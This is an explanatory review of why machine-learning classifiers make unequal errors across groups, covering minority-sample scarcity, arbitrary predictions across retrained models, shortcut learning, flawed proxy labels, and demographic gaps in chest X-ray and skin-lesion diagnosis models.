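Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, tested which extra examples help a neural network. The rare class in their experiment was dogs, not a group of people. They started with 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, set aside a fifth for validation, and trained convolutional networks, a common design for images. The training methods already gave more weight to errors on dogs.

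Adding only dog pictures raised accuracy by about 6% on a test set with 1,000 pictures of each animal. Adding only cat pictures produced little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original 5:1 ratio was less than 2% better than adding dog pictures alone.

To classify a picture, a network has to learn whether such pictures are more typical of cats or of dogs. Unlimited cat pictures would reveal everything about cats but leave the network just as uncertain about dogs. Chatterji and colleagues turn this into a proof about the hardest problems in a broad family. For these, no method can guarantee that its error, beyond what is unavoidable, falls faster than

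1 / (number of rare examples)^(1/3)

The number of common examples does not affect this lower limit on excess error. Halving the limit requires eight times as many rare examples. With 100 rare examples, the limit is only about 0.04 percentage points, so it is more useful for showing which examples matter than for predicting actual error rates.

A second proof covers groups that share the same relationship between features and labels but differ in which features are typical. Its limit depends on the overlap τ, which is 0 if the groups have no features in common and 1 if their features are distributed identically. The number of examples in the formula becomes

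n_small × (2 − τ) + n_large × τ

With 100 examples from the small group and 10,000 from the large one, this is 200 at zero overlap, 299 at 1% overlap and 5,150 at 50%. The large group's data can therefore be very useful if the groups are similar, but of almost no use if they are not.

### Arbitrary predictions

Variance also means that the prediction for a person can depend on which examples happened to be in the training set. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained logistic regression models on 100 random resamples of data on defendants from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. All 100 models made the same prediction for one person but split evenly on another. If a court used any one of these models, its prediction for the second person would be effectively random.

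Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two different models picked at random agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", it is

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

With 100 models, a unanimous prediction scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.82, an 80–20 split scores 0.68 and an even split scores just under 0.5. The score measures only agreement, so it is still 1 when every model makes the same wrong prediction about someone.

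Cooper and colleagues repeated the exercise with 101 random forests. About half the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least about 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter had scores of about 0.5, meaning that the models were split roughly evenly. White and non-white defendants had almost the same distribution of scores, so comparing error rates between these groups would not have revealed the problem.

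Men make up two-thirds of the census income dataset, but predictions were more arbitrary for them than for women, so having more examples did not make predictions for men more consistent.

To reduce arbitrariness, Cooper and colleagues combined the models by majority vote and withheld a prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75. With random forests on COMPAS, this left more than half of the people without a prediction. A second version, which first averaged groups of models, withheld predictions for only about 11% of people but made more errors on the rest.

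They report that almost all the benchmark tasks were close to fair once they accounted for variance. The census income data was one of two exceptions. They conclude that many published group gaps partly reflect the choice of a single model from many possible ones. Small benchmarks are especially prone to this, and most common benchmarks have fewer than 25,000 examples.

Training many models is sound advice, but the claim that gaps mostly vanish is too strong. On COMPAS, the logistic regression models had nearly equal total error rates for non-white and white defendants (33.0% and 33.2%), and the reported false positive rates were also close (14.7% and 12.6%). However, the reported false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error rate, so they are shares of everyone in the group. Under the usual definition, which divides false positives by the number of people who did not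 reoffend, the rates are roughly 29% for non-white and 21% for white defendants. The second version of the voting method lowers them to about 25% and 18%, which still leaves a gap.

Some gaps in total error also persisted. When logistic regression predicted employment from newer census data, its error was about 5 percentage points higher for women than for men, both before and after voting.

The COMPAS results come from logistic regression, decision trees and random forests, none of which are neural networks. Cooper and colleagues cite later work in which Ko and colleagues found that combining deep networks can also make results fairer.

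### Large groups with worse results

Having more examples of a group does not always lead to better results for it. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models that write reports on chest X-rays, scoring them on clinically significant errors and on word overlap with the original reports. On MIMIC-CXR, a large American dataset, White patients were the largest racial group, but none of the models performed best on them. Results were almost always best for Black patients, who had fewer than half as many examples. On PadChest, which has reports in Spanish, patients over 65 greatly outnumbered younger ones but never had the best scores.

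These models generate text, so the findings may not apply to classifiers that output a single label. Some of the models, such as Qwen2.5, are general-purpose systems trained on much more than these X-rays, so the group counts in one dataset are a poor measure of their training data. Scores for the smallest groups are also unreliable. One analysis of the MIMIC-CXR test data included 1,381 White and 427 Black patients, but only 77 Asian and 51 Hispanic patients.

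Bhosale and colleagues suggest that the gaps have several causes, including differences in how hospitals take the images and in how common diseases are in each group. Older patients may also have more conditions visible in a single X-ray, which would make it harder to write an accurate report. A group with harder X-rays would have a higher d in the learning-curve formula, and adding more of the same images would not bring its error down to the level of other groups.

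## Shortcuts and flawed labels that more examples do not fix

More data reduces some errors but not others. A network may learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the condition of interest. The labels may also record something other than what the developers want to predict. Either problem can affect one group of people more than another, even in a dataset with millions of examples.

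### How a network comes to rely on a shortcut

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on X-rays. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which networks relied on these drains to detect collapsed lungs and did badly on untreated patients. The table uses an invented dataset of 10,000 X-rays to show how this could happen.

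| | Chest drain | No chest drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 900 (9%) | 100 (1%) |
| No collapsed lung | 200 (2%) | 8,800 (88%) |

A network that uses only the presence of a drain classifies 9,700 of the X-rays correctly, or 97%. It catches 90% of the collapsed lungs but misses all of the untreated ones, which make up 1% of the data. Suppose that a second network uses only the appearance of the lung and is right 95% of the time in every cell of the table, because some collapses are faint. Its overall accuracy is lower, but it is far more useful for finding new cases.

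Training tends to pick up the easier feature first. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) study this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, using a simple model with three kinds of input: a real feature that always goes with the label, a shortcut that agrees with the label in 90% of training cases, and random details specific to each example. They made the shortcut's signal stronger so the model would learn it faster, and the model soon classified those 90% of cases correctly.

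Without the random details, the model could correct its remaining errors only by learning the real feature, and it did well on new cases. When the details were included, it could memorise the exceptions to the shortcut by fitting each one through details that no other example shared. Once the training errors were gone, training no longer moved the weights towards the real feature, and the model failed on new cases that contradicted the shortcut.

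Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this result for linear models. It holds even as the number of training examples grows without limit, if there are enough random details and the shortcut is strong enough.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, suggest why a network learns the shortcut when it could fit the data either way. Memorising an example takes extra weight, and training tends to favour solutions with small weights, so it favours the feature that leaves fewer examples to memorise. In the X-ray example, relying on the drain leaves 300 examples to memorise, and relying on the lung leaves 500. Doubling the number of X-rays of every type raises these counts to 600 and 1,000, so training would still favour the drain. If developers instead add 250 X-rays of untreated patients with collapsed lungs,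 the counts become 550 for the drain and about 513 for the lung, so training would favour the lung. These counts are only a rough guide, since a real network can combine both features, but they show why the type of example added can matter more than the number.

### Do larger networks make it worse?

A larger network can memorise more exceptions, so it might rely more on shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender and blond men are rare. They trained networks to recognise blond hair and reweighted the examples so that errors on rare combinations of hair colour and gender counted more. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on the combination it classified worst. In the largest networks, that rate exceeded 60%, although their average error across all photographs was lower.

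The imbalance between cells appeared to be essential. In simulations with equal cells, larger models did better even in the worst cell. The researchers also discarded photographs from CelebA until all four cells were the same size. This left 3.4% of the training data, but a large network trained on that subset had a worst-cell error of just 15.1%.

Later results suggest that larger networks are not worse in general. Pham and colleagues trained networks of many sizes without reweighting and found that larger ones did no worse in the worst cell. Among networks already trained on other data, larger ones did better on two of the four tasks. On photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, moving from an 18-layer to a 152-layer network cut the worst-cell error by about 18%. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that, without reweighting, the worst-cell error was high at every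 size.

The largest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), covers 194 models that learn to match pictures with text. It measures the rank correlation between a model's size and its results, where 1 means that larger models always do better and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.68 for general object recognition and 0.48 for worst-cell accuracy on CelebA. It was only 0.05 on a test with two shortcuts, where both the background and a nearby object could mislead the model about a car's type.

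In 26 comparisons of models that differed only in size, the larger model's worst-cell accuracy on the car test was 4.2 percentage points lower on average. But it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13, so using a larger model does not consistently improve or reduce worst-cell accuracy.

The amount of training data was more clearly related to accuracy on the car test, with a correlation of 0.41. One possible reason is that larger collections contain more pictures that contradict a given shortcut. How the pictures are selected also seems to matter. Models trained on a filtered dataset of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% in the worst cell, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the averages mix different model designs, so they don't support that conclusion.

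### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In medical images, the shortcut can be the hospital where the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on the Mount Sinai and NIH images, separately and together, and tested them all on the Indiana images.

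| Training data | AUROC on new images from the same source | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The score of 0.931 for the combined data is misleading. Within each hospital, the combined network did about as well as the network trained there alone, scoring 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Most of its apparent advantage therefore came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals.

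Combining the data may still have helped in Indiana, where the combined network had the highest score of the three. But Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so these scores are imprecise.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on images from those hospitals but worse in Indiana. The number of pneumonia cases was the same throughout, so a shortage of cases cannot explain the decline.

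Early COVID-19 detectors had an extreme version of this problem because developers often took X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from separate datasets. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* attributes most of such models' performance to shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that even contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings, can be shortcuts. Testing at another hospital may not reveal the problem if the same shortcut works there too. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), which compares training methods meant to prevent shortcuts, also lists patients' demographics as possible shortcuts.

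### Race in medical images

Networks can infer a patient's self-reported race from images in which doctors see no sign of it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained for this task reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks still performed well on data from other hospitals.

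The researchers could not find the source of this information. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Removing the bright pixels that show bone density made little difference. Networks usually predicted race almost as well from a ninth of the X-ray as from the whole, and they did better than chance even on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts, also found signs of race and sex in X-rays with no recorded disease.

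Deleting the race field from a hospital's records therefore does not remove the information, because a network can recover it from the image. But this does not show that a network uses race to diagnose disease. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain how one set of features can serve two unrelated predictions. Suppose there are two independent features, x₁ and x₂, which vary equally:

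disease score = x₁ + x₂

race score = x₁ − x₂

The disease score and the race score use the same features, so a researcher could train a new last layer on a disease network to predict race. But the two scores are uncorrelated, and the race score does not affect the diagnosis.

Studies of real networks have reached different conclusions about how much race affects a network's diagnoses. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of chest X-ray models and measured how accurately a new last layer could predict age, race or sex from each model's features. Models that encoded these characteristics more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the cases they highlight. They conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlations alone do not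 prove this, because some training settings might increase both the encoding and the gap, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode a characteristic without using it.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether diagnosis uses the patient characteristics that models encode. They took features from large pre-trained models and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient's race. They then retrained the last layer to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia. Race could be predicted from the original features with an AUROC of 0.83, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by an average of only 0.0015. Removing heart failure, which was harder to predict from the features, lowered it by 0.018. Removing race also barely reduced the difference in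 AUROC between the best-served and worst-served racial groups, which fell from 0.071 to 0.070.

These results are evidence against a simple race shortcut in the models tested, but they don't rule out a more complex one. After the subtraction, a nonlinear classifier could still predict race from the features with an AUROC of 0.91. The tests also kept the features fixed, whereas developers often retrain the whole network for a particular diagnosis. Most of the evidence comes from one Boston hospital. The test data can also cause part of a gap between groups. Glocker and colleagues found that the gaps shrank when they corrected for differences between racial groups in characteristics such as age and disease rates.

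### When the label measures something else

Developers often lack a record of the outcome they care about, so they train on a proxy label, a recorded outcome used in its place. A proxy can distort comparisons between groups if its relationship to the real target differs between them. Suppose a health system uses predicted cost as a proxy for medical need, and it spends $1,000 per unit of need on patients in group A but only $700 on patients in group B, who have more trouble getting care. If it offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, patients in group A qualify when their need exceeds 8 units, but patients in group B qualify only when theirs exceeds about 11.4 units. More data from group B would only make the $700 estimate more precise.

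A real case of this kind became widely known in 2019. Obermeyer's talk *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions* describes a system that selected patients for extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, because the system predicted costs and Black patients had lower costs than White patients in equally poor health. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the system automatically selected, and removing the bias would have raised their share to 46.5%.

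*The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a briefing by the US health policy organisation KFF, attributes the difference in spending to unequal access to care. Obermeyer explains in an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* that the health system in the study used the scores in practice, running the algorithm three times a year to produce a list of patients.

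This system predicted costs accurately and was not a neural classifier trained on scarce data, so its bias had a separate cause. A neural network trained on a small dataset could be biased for both reasons, and collecting more examples would address only the scarcity.

The case was still drawing attention in June 2026, when Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since the study in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). In October, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, listed bias among the familiar problems that can undermine medical AI in practice and called for separate analysis of patient subgroups. Continued attention to bias does not show that health systems have stopped ranking patients by cost.

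Arrest can be a flawed proxy for crime in the same way. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group commit an offence within two years. If police arrest 40 of the offenders in group A and 20 in group B, a classifier trained on arrests will learn that group A is twice as risky, although the groups offend at the same rate. Its scores could be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still be wrong about crime, and testing them against later arrests would not reveal the error. The size of the distortion depends on how much policing differs between the groups. Arrest records omit undetected offences, so they cannot show this difference. Arrests of innocent people can distort the label further.

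### What doubling the data would show

One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what would happen if developers doubled the number of examples from an under-represented group.

| Main cause of the group's errors | Effect of doubling its data | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Error falls noticeably | Further examples from the group |
| Uninformative measurements | Error hardly changes | Better measurements |
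| A shortcut | Error stays high where the shortcut misleads, if the new data have the same mix | Examples that contradict the shortcut |
| A flawed proxy label | Error against the proxy may fall, but the distortion remains | A label closer to the real target |

In the earlier learning-curve example, where the group's error could not fall below 5%, increasing its examples from 100 to 200 would reduce the error from 15% to about 12%. Developers can use the data they already have to get a first indication of whether scarcity is the main cause of a group's errors. If training on half of the group's examples gives about the same error as training on all of them, it probably is not, although random variation can hide a real difference in a small group.

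Detecting a flawed proxy requires an independent measure of the target, at least for a sample of people. In the healthcare case, researchers compared the health of patients who had the same risk score. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed the problem.

If the extra examples come from a hospital where the disease is much more common, the network may learn to recognise that hospital, as in the pneumonia study. Its error on the combined data would then fall even if it had become no better at detecting the disease.

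## Unequal accuracy in diagnosis from medical images

Neural networks that read medical images are often less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. Much of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them for research. A shortage of training images from a group explains some of the gaps, but others affect groups with plenty of images.

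### From the scan to the diagnosis

Developers usually take scans from a hospital's archive. Labeling hundreds of thousands of images would take radiologists a very long time, so a program usually extracts a label for each scan from the report a doctor wrote at the time. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes the main public collections.

| Collection | Images | Where the labels come from |
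|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH, US) | 112,120 | Keywords in the reports |
| CheXpert (Stanford, US) | 224,316 | A program that marks findings as present, absent or uncertain |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston, US) | 377,110 | Researchers extract them from the reports |
| PadChest (Spain) | Over 160,000 | Radiologists for 27% of reports' tags, a neural network for the rest |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 18,000 | Radiologists |

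A neural network that reads X-rays is often trained first on everyday photographs. It gives a probability for each finding, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and a threshold turns each probability into a yes or a no. A hospital could use these answers to decide which patients a doctor sees first.

Small or skewed data can affect several of these steps. The archive contains images only from patients who came to that hospital. Of the MIMIC-CXR images with a recorded race, 67.6% are from White patients, 18.6% from Black patients, 6.4% from Hispanic patients and 3.2% from Asian patients, according to Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. The labelling program may misread a report, and the report may omit a disease that the doctor missed. Developers also tend to choose one threshold for everyone,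 and the largest groups influence that choice most.

### Changing only the ratio of men to women

To find out whether a skewed mix of patients causes a gap in accuracy, researchers have to change only the mix. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, using X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. They trained networks to detect 14 findings, using training sets in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the patients.

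All the sets from one collection were the same size, and men and women had the same number of images for each disease. Therefore, neither the total amount of data nor class imbalance could explain a difference. The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and tested every network on men and women separately.

Networks trained only on men had a lower AUROC for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. The pattern appeared in both collections and with three network designs. When one sex made up 25% of the training set, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. A balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set containing only that sex.

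Larrazabal and colleagues conclude that diversity gives the network additional information. Their result also fits a learning curve that flattens as images are added. Halving the number of images of women, by going from an all-female set to a balanced set of the same size, did no measurable harm, but halving it again did. Images of men may have made up for some of the missing images of women.

In *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment on detecting COVID-19, with 11 different ratios of women to men. They judged the effect consistent but not large. The networks had to distinguish COVID-19 from normal X-rays, from other pneumonia, and from both together. Sex had a slight effect on two of these three tasks. In a separate test, they trained networks on one age range at a time.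 Age affected all three tasks, though again not by much.

This is a weak test of the original finding. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from separate collections, as with other early COVID-19 detectors, so the networks may have relied on differences between the collections rather than signs of the disease. If this worked equally well for men and women, it could have hidden a gap between them in how accurately the networks recognised the disease itself.

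Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, found that the ratio of men to women in the training data affected results differently for each sex. They trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using seven ratios from all men to all women. Each training set had about 3,500 images, half of them malignant, and the test set was balanced.

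| Share of women in training | Which sex the ordinary network served better |
|---|---|
| 0%, 5% or 25% | Men |
| 50%, 75% or 95% | Neither |
| 100% | Women, by a smaller margin |

With 95% women, the training set included only about 180 images of men, yet the network did as well for men as for women. With 95% men, about 180 images of women were not enough to close the gap. The researchers used five random splits for each mix of men and women and ran no significance tests, so small differences between mixes could be due to chance.

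The effect of age in the same study is harder to explain by a shortage of training images. Patients aged 50 or under had the best results whichever age groups dominated the training data. In the set weighted towards older patients, about 117 of the 2,348 training images (5%) came from patients aged 50 or under, while about 820 came from patients over 80. Something other than the number of examples must favour the younger patients, and their lesions may be easier to classify.

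Other studies also show that the proportion of men and women in the training data does not by itself determine whether a network is equally accurate for both. Slides from FAIMI, a workshop on fairness in medical imaging, describe a network that had a higher AUROC for men than for women even though it was trained only on data from women. Raumanns and colleagues cite a study by Klingenberg and colleagues, in which a network trained on a balanced set of brain scans was markedly better at detecting Alzheimer's disease in women. They also cite Sies and colleagues, who found no significant gap between the sexes in a commercial skin-cancer network trained mostly on images of men.

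### Ill patients labelled healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on collections of chest X-rays without altering the mix of patients, then looked for differences in errors between patient groups. The collections were MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of all three, which had 707,626 images. The networks' average AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.86.

They concentrated on the label "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows no disease. A false "no finding" could put an ill patient at the back of the queue, whereas a patient with the wrong disease label would still see a doctor. They call the frequency of this error the underdiagnosis rate:

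underdiagnosis rate = P(labelled "no finding" | ill, group)

The false positive rate for the label "no finding" is the share of ill patients that the network misses.

In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women than for men, and patients under 20 had the highest rate of any age group. The rate was also higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for other racial groups, and for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Belonging to two of these groups often raised the rate further. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid had some of the highest rates.

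Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data, but in ChestX-ray14 the highest rates were for men and patients over 80. The researchers suggest several possible reasons. The ChestX-ray14 test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and the hospital that supplied the images admits only patients with illnesses that its doctors are studying. The "no finding" label in ChestX-ray14 also rules out a different set of diseases from the label in the other collections.

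Group size predicts these gaps poorly. Women account for 48% of the images in MIMIC-CXR, so they are barely under-represented. Asian patients have about half as many images as Hispanic patients, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues do not list Asian patients among the groups with high underdiagnosis. They also report that the smallest intersecting groups did not consistently have the worst results. Patients under 20, with 2.2% of the images, are the clearest case in which scarcity could matter, but their rate of illness also differs from that of older patients.

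### Disease rates, labels and a shared threshold

Groups with more missed cases generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks selectively underdiagnose these groups, since a network that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. Critics accept the pattern but question its cause. Using a single threshold for all groups can produce it even if the network distinguishes ill from healthy patients equally well in each.

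Suppose that half of a hospital's older patients are ill but only a quarter of the younger ones. In both groups, the evidence in the images of ill and healthy patients follows two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. A perfectly calibrated network that can recognise a patient's age starts from the disease rate π in that age group and adds the evidence:

raw score = ln(π / (1 − π)) + evidence in the image

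The starting point is 0 for older patients and −1.1 for younger ones, so the same evidence gives a younger patient a lower score. The results below use a threshold of 0.5 for all patients.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 50% | 25% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ill patients called healthy | 16% | 33% |
| Healthy patients called ill | 16% | 6% |
| Ill patients among those called healthy | 16% | 10% |

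The network misses ill younger patients at twice the rate it misses ill older ones. But among patients it calls healthy, the younger ones are less likely to be ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. Among patients labelled "no finding", the share who were ill tended to be lower for women and younger people, which the researchers attribute to differences in disease rates.

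Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the threshold explanation in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They kept the features of nine public image networks fixed and trained a last layer on each network for each of 13 chest findings, which gave 117 models. Each model had one threshold, set to catch 80% of cases in the validation data. They compared racial groups within each of the two hospitals that record race. In their study, a false positive means that a model detected a disease the patient didn't have, not that it wrongly reported "no finding".

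| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant racial gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant racial gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median gap in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| AUROC gap typically needed for significance | 0.082 | 0.065 |

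Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that racial gaps in such models are mainly due to the threshold. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the median model caught 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. It gave false alarms for 13% of Hispanic patients and 28% of White patients without the finding.

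The study supports the threshold explanation but does not show that the models rank patients equally well in every group. Its tests would usually have missed a real AUROC gap of 0.05. They also had more data for measuring false alarms than missed cases, because most X-rays do not show any given finding. That may be one reason no racial gap in sensitivity was statistically significant, even though some were large.

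Some earlier studies may have overstated the gaps. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled data from the two hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC, although none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so comparing races in the pooled data partly meant comparing hospitals. Treating several X-rays of one patient as independent also caused errors. When the researchers assigned race at random, 52% of tests that counted images showed a "significant" gap in false positive rates, compared with 5% of tests that counted patients.

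Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had a significant gap in AUROC between age groups, so changing their decision thresholds could not remove the whole difference. Most gaps between insurance types were no longer significant when the researchers compared patients of similar ages. Medicare mainly covers older people, and patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of its X-rays but 28% of Medicaid's.

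Errors in the labels complicate the dispute further. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Bernhardt and colleagues, who argued that differences in label quality and disease rates make underdiagnosis hard to study. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had also raised concerns about the labels. Nobody had checked whether the labelling programs worked equally well for every group, and doctors are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups. If doctors miss more disease in women, the recorded disease rate for women will be too low, and a network trained on those records will learn to give women lower scores. The measured gap could then be too small, because a network that repeats a doctor's mistake is counted as correct.

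Even if the threshold explains most of a gap, ill patients in one group are still more likely to be sent home. One response is to set a separate threshold for each group, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see several problems with this. Small groups provide too little data to set a threshold accurately, and each added characteristic multiplies the number of thresholds. Their categories (two sexes, five age bands, six racial groups and three types of insurance) would require 180 thresholds. Race also has no sharp boundaries, and people's descriptions of their own race can change. Finally, equalising both kinds of error may require deliberately making predictions worse for some patients.

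Thresholds need not depend on race, however. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view (whether the beam passed through the chest from the front or the back). They did not test any change of threshold themselves.

### Has large-scale pretraining removed the gaps?

Newer systems learn from very large image collections before being used for a particular diagnosis. Some are vision-language models, which learn to match X-rays with the text of their reports, without separate disease labels. A user can then ask about a disease in words, even one the model never had a label for.

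In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five image collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 CheXpert images, its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for three findings, and its accuracy matched or exceeded that of three radiologists. But the share of cases missed varied more between groups for CheXzero than for the radiologists, whether patients were grouped by sex, age, race, or race and sex together.

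The comparison with radiologists is less certain than it looks. Black patients account for about 5% of the images in CheXpert. If their share of the test set is similar, it includes only around 36 images of Black patients, and not all of those show the disease. The published p-values are as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is implausible for so few patients. The researchers probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the same images as separate evidence. They also averaged the three radiologists' assessments, which would tend to reduce chance differences between groups.

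Gaps also appeared in larger test sets. In MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero wrongly reported "no finding" more often for women, younger adults and Black patients, and the rate was even higher for Black women. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

In PadChest, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. For 31 of these findings, the share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women, and for 45 it differed by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. The most extreme results are unreliable. For breathing tubes in the neck, the model missed every case in one of these age groups and none in the other, but only 163 images across all ages showed such a tube.

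CheXzero's pretraining therefore did not remove the gaps. The model learned from doctors' reports instead of separate disease labels, but those doctors' diagnoses may have been biased. Yang and colleagues used a single threshold for all groups, so differences in disease rates could explain part of what they found.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining more directly by pretraining 22 networks in different ways, some on a set with 5,576 X-rays from each of five racial categories. The median racial gap in false positive rate within hospitals was 9.6 points with this balanced set and 8.9 points with the usual mix. A network with random weights and no pretraining had a gap of 9.3 points. But in every case they trained the last layer on the usual mix of patients, so the experiment does not show what would happen if developers balanced all the training data.

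*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a model pretrained on brain scans. Its AUROC for cancer, dementia and two other conditions was broadly similar across ages, sexes and races. The main gaps were between makes of scanner, one of which had dominated the pretraining data. Even with similar AUROCs, however, the model could miss more cases in one group than in another at the threshold a hospital chooses.

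### Skin images

Skin colour changes how a lesion looks in a photograph, so a shortage of images of dark skin could directly affect diagnosis. Researchers usually sort patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the palest skin) to type VI (the darkest). Training collections have far fewer images of darker skin and of young people, heise online reported in April 2026 in an article about a German project to generate artificial images. In December, Gesund.at's *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt* (2026) reported that another study had found considerable gaps in dermatology databases.

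*Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) reports some of the largest measured gaps. It compares the sensitivity of three networks across skin tones, sorted first into three groups and then into six.

| Overall sensitivity | Gap with three skin-tone groups | Gap with six skin-tone groups |
|---|---|---|
| 74.9% | 26.0 points | 35.3 points |
| 64.8% | 9.9 points | 20.4 points |
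| 73.5% | 21.6 points | 29.2 points |

Broad groups can therefore hide differences between the people in them. But dividing the same images into more groups leaves fewer images in each, so the gap between the best and worst results tends to widen by chance alone.

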